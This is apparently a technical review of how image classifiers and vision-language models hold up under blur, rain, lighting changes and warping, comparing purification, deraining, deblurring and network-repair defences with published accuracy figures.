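| Adversarial training on L-infinity noise | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
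| Adversarial training on warping | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure withstood warping about as well as a network trained on it, which seems to contradict the argument about moved edges, but the attacks in this test were probably too weak. A proper attack on a purifier uses the gradient through the whole denoising process, averaged over many runs because the process is random. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) report such an attack in *AMRM-Pure*, with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 runs per step. At the same noise limits, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 kept only 38.0% accuracy against L-infinity noise and 54.7% against L2 noise. They did not repeat the warping test, but DiffPure's 55.0% accuracy against warping is probably too high as well.

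One purifier uses a model that reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Adversarial noise makes these reconstructions worse, so the purifier adjusts the image until they improve. On CIFAR-10, the best version kept accuracy at 62.1% against L-infinity noise and 73.6% against L2 noise.

Dou and colleagues also test the method on unseen threats, but these are L1 and L2 noise, after fine-tuning on L-infinity noise. Good results on them are weak evidence of how it handles blur or warping. The method also keeps its own correction within a small L-infinity limit. With a limit of 8 levels, it could not undo the one-pixel shift or even the three-pixel blur, which changed values by 50.

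### Estimating the transformation as well as the image

NAPPure, the method of Nan and colleagues, looks for a clean image x and transformation parameters ε that together explain the attacked image x′. It uses the general form f(x, ε) and maximises the sum of three terms:

log p(x) + log p(ε) + log p(x′ | x, ε)

The first term is high when x looks like an ordinary picture. The second is a prior on the parameters, which favours mild transformations. The third is high when applying the transformation to x reproduces x′. In practice, the software minimises

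‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(ε) + λ₂ · ‖x′ − f(x, ε)‖²

Here D is the denoiser of a diffusion model, which removes noise of strength σ more accurately when x is a probable image. The penalty φ is zero for the parameter setting that leaves the image unchanged and usually grows with the squared distance from it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The software starts with the attacked image and that parameter setting, then alternately adjusts the image and the parameters, usually for 500 rounds.

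Suppose a row of pixels has the values 50, 100, 150 and 200. A three-pixel box blur would produce this row from a sharp edge, but the original could also have had a soft edge. The table shows the penalties for three explanations, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 and the weights that Nan and colleagues chose for blurred traffic signs (0.001 and 3).

| Clean image | Transformation | Parameter penalty | Reconstruction penalty |
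|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100, 150, 200 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 50, 200, 200 | Box blur | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 50, 50, 200, 200 | None | 0 | 0.23 |

The third explanation sharpens the edge without accounting for the blur, so the reconstruction term penalises it heavily. The choice between the other two depends almost entirely on whether the diffusion model assigns a higher probability to a sharp edge there.

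If f(x, ε) = x + ε and every ε is equally probable, the method reduces to ordinary purification. For any image x, setting ε = x′ − x reproduces x′ perfectly, so only log p(x) is left to maximise. This is the objective of an existing purifier that moves an image towards higher probability. Only the starting point ties the result to the input, so the image can drift into another class. A small blur or warp can account for far fewer differences between x and x′, so the reconstruction term limits the drift.

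### NAPPure's results

Nan and colleagues tested the method on 32-by-32-pixel images from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The attacker could apply a 5-by-5-pixel blur with tuned weights, cover a 7-by-7-pixel square in the centre with a tuned pattern, move pixels by up to 1.2 pixels before smoothing, or add noise of up to 24 levels. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. Each adversarially trained network had trained on the same attack it was tested against.

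| Defence | Blur | Occlusion | Warping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial training | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 47.9 |
| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
| Image likelihood only | 53.3 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 79.1 |
| NAPPure | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure-joint | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

NAPPure averaged 70.8% across blur, occlusion and warping, compared with 43.2% for DiffPure and 33.8% for adversarial training. Maximising image likelihood alone worked well against noise, but against blur and occlusion it did no better than no defence.

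The advantage is smaller on other images, especially for blur.

| Images | Defence | Blur | Occlusion | Warping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 59.4 | 69.7 | 23.1 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | NAPPure | 66.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 20.8 | 43.0 | 7.8 | 46.9 |
| ImageNet | NAPPure | 21.5 | 48.1 | 21.5 | 60.2 |

Each test used 512 images, so the difference for blur on ImageNet is about three images. The blur attack starts from a heavily blurred image, which may leave too little detail to recover. Against warping on ImageNet, maximising likelihood alone reached 18.0%, so estimating the warp added only 3.5 points.

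Nan and colleagues suggest that the gains are larger on traffic signs because recognising a sign depends more on clear outlines. On clean images, NAPPure lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.7% to between 84.4% and 91.9%, depending on which transformation it was set up to correct. It lowered accuracy on clean traffic-sign images by less than 2 percentage points.

The attacks were white-box and aimed at each defence, but may have been too weak. DiffPure kept 79.1% accuracy against noise on CIFAR-10 in this study, but Dou and colleagues list 42.2% for it under their stronger attack and 78.5% under one that only approximates the purifier's gradient. The classifiers and diffusion models differ between the studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that all the purifiers' scores here are too high. Nan and colleagues report no further attack redesigned for NAPPure. The adversarial training baseline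 also looks weak. It scored 35.4% against the same noise, while the smaller ResNet-50 in Nie and colleagues' table scored 49.0%.

Part of NAPPure's advantage may come from being harder to attack rather than from restoring pictures better. To choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂, Nan and colleagues warped traffic signs to fool the undefended classifier, without taking the purifier into account. Accuracy after purification was about 46% with both weights at zero, which leaves only image likelihood, and 57% with the best weights, a gap of about 11 points. In the main test, where the attacker also targeted the purifier, the gap between the two approaches was 43 points. The method is also sensitive to the weights, since bad choices lowered accuracy to 4%.

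### Knowing the transformation, and the time it takes

NAPPure's main limitation is that the engineer must specify the type of transformation. It estimates a blur's strength and shape, but it doesn't detect whether an image is blurred or warped. It can handle some variation within a type. With a 5-by-5 blur kernel, it kept 91.8% accuracy against blurs of 3 by 3 pixels. Nan and colleagues say it remains effective as long as the attacker's kernel is no larger than its own.

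NAPPure-joint loosens this requirement by applying all four transformations in sequence. It mixes the result of each with the untransformed image, w · f(x, ε) + (1 − w) · x, and also estimates the weight w. If the attacker did not use a transformation, its w can approach zero, which removes its effect. On traffic signs, average accuracy against blur, occlusion and warping fell from 70.8% to 56.9%, still well above DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against warping fell from 48.2% to 25.4%, about the same as DiffPure.

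Against an attack that combined weaker forms of all four changes, the joint version did best, keeping 54.5% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 37.1% for NAPPure without the mixing weights and 30.0% for DiffPure. It still needs a list of transformations that includes the attacker's, and the tests did not cover any outside that list, such as exposure changes.

Purification is also slow. Dou and colleagues measured 12.4 seconds for DiffPure on a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 pictures and 81.5 seconds on 32 ImageNet photographs, using an A40 graphics processor. That is about 2.5 seconds per photograph, far too long for live video. Nan and colleagues report the number of rounds instead of the time. Each round needs a forward pass through the diffusion model and a backward pass for the gradient. Against occlusion on traffic signs, accuracy was 63.5% after 100 rounds, 72.3% after 200 and 74.2% after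 500. It then fell to 60.7% at 1,000 rounds, probably because the software over-adjusted the parameters.

### Deblurring

A network trained to sharpen blurred pictures is a more direct solution if blur is the expected problem. Guo and colleagues tested one, DeblurGANv2, on images made with their motion-blur attack ABBA, then retrained it on ABBA images and repeated the test. For comparison, they used the version of the attack with equal weights. All the blurred images came from attacks on Inception-v3, and the table gives success rates in per cent.

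| Attack and target | No deblurring | DeblurGANv2 | Retrained on ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, Inception-v3 | 65.3 | 31.4 | 22.9 |
| ABBA, Inception-v4 | 31.1 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Equal weights, Inception-v3 | 36.4 | 15.2 | 26.4 |
| Equal weights, Inception-v4 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 18.1 |

The original DeblurGANv2, trained on ordinary motion blur, more than halved the success rates of both equal-weight blur and ABBA against Inception-v3. On Inception-v4, it removed about half of the errors caused by equal-weight blur but less than a quarter of those caused by ABBA. Longer kernels made ABBA even harder to undo.

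Retraining improved the defence against ABBA but undid much of the protection against equal-weight blur. Guo and colleagues call the combination of ABBA and deblurring promising, and it may be for someone mainly worried about an attacker, since the success rate of the more successful of the two attacks on Inception-v3 fell from 31.4% to 26.4%. For a camera that mostly encounters ordinary motion blur, the retrained network would probably be worse than the original. Training on both kinds of blur might avoid the trade-off, but the experiment did not test this.

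Both attacks were also computed without the deblurring network. A deblurring network is differentiable, so an attacker who knew about it could include it in the gradient calculation and search for a blur that still fools the classifier after deblurring. The reported success rates are therefore a lower limit on what such an attacker could achieve.

### Deraining

Zhai and colleagues used their adversarial rain to train networks that remove rain. For each training picture, they generated several layers of adversarial rain, mixed them with random weights and added the mixture to either the clean picture or an already rainy version. The network then learned to recover the clean picture. They wanted to include rain that is particularly harmful to classifiers, which standard training sets may lack.

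This improved picture quality on two standard sets of rainy images. On one set, it raised the PSNR of a deraining network called PreNet from 29.4 to 30.7 dB. Mixing layers of ordinary rain in the same way gave 30.1 dB, so about half the gain came from more varied rain and didn't depend on optimising the rain against a classifier.

They also measured how well Inception-v3 classified the NeurIPS 2017 photographs:

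| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 95.9% |
| Rainy | 54.5% |
| Rainy, after PreNet | 82.4% |
| Rainy, after PreNet trained with adversarial rain | 85.6% |

Three other classifiers and a second deraining network gave similar results. Ordinary deraining recovers most of the lost accuracy, and training with adversarial rain adds about 3 points. Zhai and colleagues call the method "defensive deraining", but they tested it on ordinary rain, so their classification results do not show whether it stops an adversarial rain attack.

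### Attacks on the restoration network

Restoration networks are neural networks, so an attacker can target them too. In *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) used PGD to add small amounts of noise to rainy pictures before six deraining networks processed them, with L-infinity limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. The attack made the derained picture as different as possible from the network's normal output, rather than raising a classifier's loss.

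On rainy street scenes, MPRNet had the best results of the networks tested when not attacked, with a PSNR of 36.3 dB, or a typical error of about 4 grey levels. Under attack, its PSNR averaged 12.8 dB over the four attack limits, an error of about 59 levels. The rainy pictures themselves had a PSNR of 19.7 dB, an error of about 26 levels, so by this measure leaving the rain in would have been better than removing it with the attacked network.

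The attacks on deraining also harmed segmentation and, to a lesser extent, pedestrian detection in the derained pictures. Yu and colleagues passed the pictures to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. When the attack maximised LPIPS distance, the average score for each of the six deraining networks was between 0.10 and 0.25. The attacker didn't need the segmentation network's weights, because computing the attack required only the deraining network and the separate network used for LPIPS.

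These results show that a deraining network can be the weak point of a system, but not that adding one makes the system easier to attack overall. Segmentation networks are vulnerable to noise too, and Yu and colleagues did not compare their attack with one aimed directly at the segmentation network. However, rain may make the noise harder to spot, and they showed an example in which the attacker changed only the pixels covered by rain.

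Yu and colleagues then built a more robust deraining network by adding several components to MPRNet and training it to give stable results under L-infinity noise. Under the LPIPS attack, the segmentation score rose from 0.25 to 0.72. The score fell to 0.31 without the adversarial training and to 0.22 without the added attention modules, which rescale the network's internal signals. The extra robustness made deraining slightly worse on pictures without adversarial noise, lowering the SSIM on street scenes from 0.98 to 0.94.

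## How vision-language models cope with blur, lighting and rain

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. In recent tests, ordinary blur or bad exposure usually lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. One might expect this, because much of the training material comes from the web, which is full of blurred, dark and overexposed photographs. However, a few distortions cause large losses, and attackers who tune lighting or rain have made small open models misclassify between 16% and 65% of images.

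### From image to answer

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe a common design with three parts:

1. A vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers.
2. A small network called a projector converts each list into the format the language model uses for words. The result is an image token.
3. The language model reads the image tokens together with the question and writes the answer.

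In one vision-language system, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a 448 by 448 pixel image becomes 256 tokens. The language model has 743 billion parameters and had learned only from text. It can therefore draw on extensive general knowledge when the image tokens are poor, which makes visual failures harder to detect.

### Small average losses and a few large ones

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open and fairly small models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It applied 49 kinds of image change, all of them common corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. Forty-two had three severity levels and seven were either on or off, which gives 133 settings.

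The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model family lost at high severity on MMBench, whose questions mostly require looking at the picture.

| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic warping | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
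| Downsampling | 4.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point, and severe darkening lowered them by 1.6 points on average. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models handle meaning well but are fragile when a change disturbs the spatial arrangement. They suggest that resampling and warping disrupt the patches that the encoder has learned to process, while changes in brightness leave the arrangement intact. This fits the earlier finding by Wani and colleagues that small sideways shifts can change Qwen3-VL's answers.

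The pattern is less general than that conclusion implies. Most of the largest losses come from upsampling and elastic warping. Downsampling is also resampling, but it did far less damage than upsampling. Rotation, shearing and changes of perspective were not among the five most harmful graded changes for any of the nine models in the main comparison on MMBench. The explanation based on patches has not been tested.

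How severe a distortion looked to people poorly predicted how much it lowered the models' scores. Mild glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, more than strong glass blur. An engineer who tested only the strongest setting would underestimate the risk.

### Why another study found these models fairly robust

Citing earlier research, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe vision-language models in *Response Wide Shut?* as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because the training data contain so many examples. For their own test, they chose corruptions that affect the models more: four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow. Each model had to pick the main object in a photograph from a list.

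| Model | Encoder, clean | Encoder, corrupted | Written answer, clean | Written answer, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% | 95.2% | 38.0% | 38.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% | 95.3% | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3% | 89.7% | 94.1% | 87.3% |

The encoder columns show how accurately a simple classifier could name the object from the encoder's output alone. Corruption reduced the classifier's accuracy more than that of the written answers. Chandhok and colleagues argue that the answers only appear more robust, because the language model was already failing to use much of what the encoder supplied. The clearest case is BLIP-2, where the classifier identified the object almost every time, but the written answers were right 38% of the time with or without corruption.

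The two studies' results are more alike than their summaries. The scores that Saxena and colleagues publish work out to an average loss of 1.7 to 3.5 points per model over all 133 settings on MMBench, less than the 6.8 points LLaVA-NeXT lost in the 2025 test. *VLM-RobustBench* is more alarming mainly because it also reports the worst settings, whose larger losses don't show in an average. The tasks also differ. A large object remains recognisable after it loses fine detail, but MMBench also includes questions that require comparing attributes or reading structured images such as charts, and those were among the most affected.

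Other tests in 2026 also found modest average effects:

- In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a model answered 59.3% of questions about photographs correctly under mild Gaussian blur and 55.3% under strong blur. Accuracy did not fall steadily with either overexposure or underexposure.
- Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images that two compact models had both handled correctly. Each model then got three wrong, although one had about 15 times as many parameters as the other.
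- *CLEAR* (2026) tested a model called Bagel on heavily degraded pictures. Its accuracy was 56.4% under motion blur, 57.6% in darkness and 61.2% under JPEG compression. Further training raised the motion-blur figure to 63.5%, so web-scale training had not exhausted the possible improvement.

### Larger models, driving and robots

There is less evidence on stronger models. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, a very large language model, after adding vision to it by training only the projector. It scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures. Brightening the pictures by up to 50%, removing all colour or adding moderate noise made no clear difference. Making the pictures 12 times as bright lowered accuracy by 17 points. The tests did not include blur, rain or warping, and a model trained on images from the start might behave differently.

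*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests models on scientific figures with selected parts blurred, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two leading commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. The best models lost 8 to 10 points when they could not infer the blurred information from the rest of the figure, and 1 to 3 points when they could.

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) applied blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping to the pictures in chemistry questions. Average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.3% for GPT-4.1, from 58.0% to 53.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 58.5% to 43.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are hard to trust because, on a second chemistry set, Claude scored 0% with clean pictures and 13.6% with parts of the pictures cut away, which suggests a problem with the prompts or with how the software read the answers. Rehman and Shafique reject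 that explanation because the result recurred in repeated runs, but a systematic fault would also recur.

For driving, the contest entry by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence that blurring the relevant parts of road views can change a model's answers. Saxena and colleagues argue that robots controlled by vision-language models will inherit the models' weaknesses. This is plausible, but they tested only question answering, not robots.

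### Lighting chosen by an attacker

The corruptions above were all preset. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, instead searched for the lighting that would do the most harm to each picture. Their attack places three lamps in the scene, each with a position, an intensity and a radius. The brightness at point z is the sum of three smooth spots:

F(z) = Σ Iᵢ · exp( −‖z − cᵢ‖² / (2rᵢ²) )

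Here cᵢ is the position of lamp i, Iᵢ is its intensity and rᵢ is its radius. A lamp has about 61% of its full effect at a distance of one radius from its centre. The diffusion model IC-Light then redraws the photograph under this lighting.

Gradients through the diffusion model are hard to obtain, so the attack uses an evolutionary search. It tries 20 lighting arrangements, keeps the settings that worked best, samples new ones around them and repeats this up to 200 times. A single picture may therefore be redrawn 4,000 times. The objective also penalises a large LPIPS distance from the original and lamps placed too close together.

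The targets were four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a text for each label and choosing the best match. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder as their first part.

### Rain in two stages

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, use the same 300 photographs and four CLIP models. Their attack first mixes a fixed layer of rain R into the picture x:

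x₁ = (1 − w) · x + w · R

The first stage tunes only the weight w, to narrow the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score of any other label. This brings the picture close to the point where its label changes. The second stage then searches for more detailed settings, including the brightness, density, length, width and direction of the streaks. It also adds lamps like those of Liu and colleagues, which multiply the picture's brightness. Rain in this attack is therefore partly a mixture and partly a change of exposure, unlike the added rain layer used against classifiers in 2020.

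The weight w can be as high as 0.7, which would leave each pixel with only 30% of its original value. Penalties discourage such heavy mixing, but how natural the result looks depends a good deal on the weight the search finds.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, tune a half-transparent coloured triangle instead. They designed it so an attacker could project it with a torch, a plastic sheet and a cut-out template. The table gives the percentage of images that each CLIP model still classified correctly in the digital tests.

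| Change | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Random lighting | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Optimised lighting | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Optimised rain and lighting | 35 | 42 | 58 | 54 |
| Optimised coloured triangle | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

If every wrong label counts as a success, the lighting attack succeeded on 16 to 54% of images, the rain attack on 42 to 65% and the triangle on 64 to 89%.

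The random-lighting row separates average-case from worst-case damage. OpenCLIP loses 26 points under random lighting and another 25 when the lighting is optimised. Random lighting accounts for 26 of the 42 points that OpenAI CLIP loses. Some of that loss may come from the redrawing, since a diffusion model can alter details as well as light. Redrawing each photograph under its original lighting would have shown how much.

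Hu and colleagues compared their attack with other lighting attacks but not with ordinary rain of the same density, so the effect of tuning the rain is unknown. The full attack lowered accuracy by 39 to 62 points. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points without the detailed raindrops and by 27 to 45 without the lamps, so the raindrops contribute more than the light.

Both groups then tested question-answering models on the altered pictures. An OpenAI model graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage it marked correct.

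| Model | Clean | Random lighting | Optimised lighting | Optimised rain and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 59 | 48 | 38 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 | 37 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 40 | 19 | 14 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 57 | 44 | 38 |

The attacks transferred without further tuning, but this was an easy case of transfer because the researchers had optimised the pictures against the type of image encoder that these models use. The models are also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and all are open. The results do not show how GPT-5.2 or any newer commercial model would respond to the same pictures.

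The pictures are also not clearly stealthy in either sense. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate their naturalness on a four-point scale. The original photographs averaged 3.65, those with random lighting 2.2 to 2.6, and those with optimised lighting 2.1 to 2.2. People might judge them differently, since GPT-4o's ratings of attacked images have diverged from human ratings before. A coloured triangle of light is plainly visible, and whether it arouses suspicion depends on the scene.

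### How prior knowledge hides a visual failure

A language model can often guess an answer without seeing the picture, using associations learned from text. It can guess that a banana is yellow because most are, and it can rule out implausible options in a multiple-choice question. These associations are called a language prior, and they keep benchmark scores up when the visual part of the system has failed.

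When Lee and colleagues removed the pictures from MMMU-Pro, GLM-5.3 still answered 41.9% of the questions correctly, whereas random guessing would give about 12%. With extremely strong noise added to the pictures, it scored 41.3% on most of the same questions. The noisy pictures helped it no more than having no pictures at all, so the 41.3% score is not evidence that the model could still make out much in them.

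Saxena and colleagues correct for this by measuring the visual gain, which is accuracy with clean pictures minus accuracy without pictures. They then divide each loss by it:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / visual gain

The visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a 9-point loss removes 19% of the gain on MMBench and 76% on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and lost 7.4 under strong upsampling, so it did slightly worse with the damaged pictures than with none. Its average over all 133 settings was slightly higher than its clean score, mostly because it used the pictures so little rather than because it was robust.

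Models that make better use of images can look less robust because they lose more accuracy when the images are degraded. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on MMMU-Pro when it answered directly, and it lost at most 9.0 points. The version that reasons before answering scored 50.0% and lost up to 23.1 points.

Models that did well on the object-naming test by Chandhok and colleagues must have used the photographs, not language priors alone. A language model without pictures scored 8.7% on the test, close to the 6.6% expected from guessing.

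The same priors make errors harder to notice, because the answer remains fluent. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which LLaVA, fitted with an encoder trained to resist adversarial noise, captioned one photograph under increasing glass blur. The captions described a table with a vase of flowers at the mildest level, a room with a window at the third, and a window with a person's reflection at the fifth. None of the captions mentioned that the picture was hard to see.

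## Repairing a deployed network from its failures

Engineers often discover that a network can't handle blur, rain or poor light only after it has made mistakes in use. Network repair means changing a trained network's weights or architecture to correct known failures while keeping its correct behaviour. The examples of failure used to guide the change are called the repair set. With about a thousand examples, researchers have raised accuracy on small images with ordinary blur and weather effects by several points, though some repairs have lowered accuracy on other kinds of damage. The main experiments use common corruptions rather than blur or rain that an attacker has optimised.

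### Debugging a network

A programmer who debugs ordinary software collects inputs that cause errors, finds the faulty lines, rewrites them and reruns the old tests to check that nothing else broke. Network repair follows the same steps, but no single line of a network is responsible for recognising a blurred dog. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, write the search for the fault and its correction as two formulas:

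W* = Locator(φ, D)
Ŵ = the values of W* that minimise J(φ, D)

Here φ is the network, J is the loss, and D contains the repair set and usually the original training images, so that the network does not unlearn them. The locator selects W*, the weights to change, and the rest stay fixed. If it selects every weight, the repair amounts to retraining the whole network.

One method, borrowed from software debugging, locates a fault by counting how often each neuron is active. If a neuron is active on a share m of the misclassified images and a share c of the correctly classified ones, its suspiciousness is m / (m + c). A neuron active on 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes scores 0.75, while one equally active on both scores 0.5. A second method looks for neurons with a large gradient, where a small adjustment would change the loss on the failures the most. The first method needs many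 test images, while the second works with fewer but ignores the successes. Qi and colleagues combine the two by multiplying each suspiciousness score by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows as the neuron's gradient gets further from the average.

*RepTran* (2026), a method for repairing transformers, evaluates a repair by its repair rate, the share of targeted errors it corrects on new images, and its break rate, the share of previously correct answers it spoils. If a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, a repair that fixes 15% of the errors and breaks 2% of the correct answers gains 150 images and loses 180, so accuracy falls.

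### Neurons, blocks or the whole network

MODE and Arachne work on individual neurons or weights. MODE compares the states of the hidden layers to find neurons responsible for misclassifications, then selects new training images to retrain those neurons. Arachne changes weights directly, without retraining, to correct one kind of mistake while affecting the network's other behaviour as little as possible. It uses both failures and correctly classified images to choose the weights, then looks for better values with particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves many candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far.

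SENSEI and DeepRepair retrain the whole network on altered pictures. For each training picture, SENSEI uses a genetic algorithm to search for the natural variation that the network handles worst, skipping pictures that the network already handles reliably. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the failures, and assumes that an engineer can collect only a few and that a network retrained on those alone may still fail on similar images. It therefore uses style transfer, which redraws one picture with the look of another, to give clean training pictures the look of the failures. A rain-streaked photograph of a truck can then help produce rain-streaked pictures of dogs and ships whose correct labels are already known. Grouping the failures into clusters makes the new pictures more varied.

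ArchRepair redesigns one block, a group of neighbouring layers, and adjusts its weights. It picks the block with the most suspicious neurons and allows new connections between the block's layers. Each connection begins as a weighted mixture of six operations, including two kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling and no connection at all. ArchRepair alternates between adjusting the block's weights on training images and adjusting the mixtures on validation images. It then keeps the operation with the largest share in each mixture and retrains the weights.

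Qi and colleagues chose to repair blocks after comparing simple weight adjustments at four levels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 started at 85.00% accuracy and reached 85.18% when they adjusted one neuron, 85.16% for one layer, 85.19% for one block and 85.73% for the whole network. Adjusting the whole network took about twice as long. They call the block a good compromise, but it beat a single neuron by only one image in 10,000. The choice is better supported by a later test, in which the full method, including the redesign, reached 88.3% on a block and only 85.0% on a single layer. The choice of block also mattered. In a ResNet-50 that started at 85.2%, repairing the most suspicious block raised accuracy to 89.6%, while repairing the block nearest the input lowered it to 82.1%.

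### ArchRepair's results by corruption

Qi and colleagues then repaired a ResNet-18 separately for each of the 15 common corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Each repair used 1,000 failures from one corruption and the clean training set. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the corruption each repair targeted.

| Corruption | Before | Arachne | SENSEI | ArchRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 61.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
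| Defocus blur | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| Motion blur | 66.3 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 76.0 |
| Snow | 71.4 | 77.9 | 73.7 | 77.9 |
| Brightness | 82.7 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Contrast | 58.7 | 75.8 | 64.9 | 79.0 |
| Elastic deformation | 74.8 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 78.1 |
| JPEG compression | 78.8 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 69.2 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 77.8 |

ArchRepair raised accuracy on every corruption except JPEG compression, where accuracy fell slightly. Its average is less than a point above Arachne's, so redesigning a block added little to what a search over individual weights achieved. The type of corruption made a much larger difference. ArchRepair gained 20 points on contrast, 6 on defocus blur and 3 on elastic deformation, a kind of warping. Arachne and SENSEI lowered accuracy on warped images even when the repair was aimed at warping.

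Even these gains may be overstated. The failures were corrupted copies of test photographs, and Qi and colleagues left those 1,000 images out of the test. But CIFAR-10-C contains every photograph at five severities, so up to 4,000 of the remaining 49,000 images could be copies of photographs whose labels the network had already seen during the repair. Qi and colleagues don't mention removing them.

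The repairs helped much less on Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes. Before repair, accuracy on the 15 corruptions was between 6% and 17%. ArchRepair raised it on 13 of them, mostly by one or two points, and lowered it on shot noise and snow. The largest gain was on contrast, from 6.1% to 10.3%. After each repair, the network still misclassified at least four in five corrupted images.

### Damage to other images

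Qi and colleagues report that repairing one corruption did not harm accuracy on clean images or on the other corruptions, and sometimes improved it. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DARTSRepair*, found serious damage when they tested DeepRepair on a different network. This network, designed for CIFAR-10 by an automatic architecture search, classified 96.3% of clean images correctly but only 32.6% of those with Gaussian noise. They took 1,000 of the noisy images it misclassified as a repair set, then tested several repair methods on the remaining failures, on clean images and on the 14 other corruptions. The original network scores 0 on the failures by definition.

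The table compares DeepRepair with AugMix, which alters pictures at random and uses no failures, and with two versions of Ren and colleagues' method. Both use the repair set to search for a new architecture. One then trains it on clean pictures alone, and the other trains it on clean pictures and the 1,000 failures. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Test images | Before | DeepRepair | AugMix | New architecture | New architecture, trained on failures |
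|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 95.3 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| Gaussian-noise failures | 0 | 29.3 | 50.4 | 18.3 | 87.8 |
| Shot noise | 45.2 | 46.1 | 67.6 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 40.8 | 71.6 | 49.3 | 75.9 |
| Defocus blur | 87.5 | 80.7 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Elastic deformation | 88.3 | 76.1 | 82.7 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| Contrast | 82.1 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| JPEG compression | 82.7 | 63.7 | 73.9 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

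DeepRepair lowered accuracy on 11 of the 14 other corruptions. The 19-point loss on JPEG compression is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain on Gaussian noise is smaller than it looks, because that row leaves out the noisy images that the original network classified correctly. Even if the repaired network had still classified all of those correctly, total accuracy on Gaussian noise would have risen only from 32.6% to about 52%.

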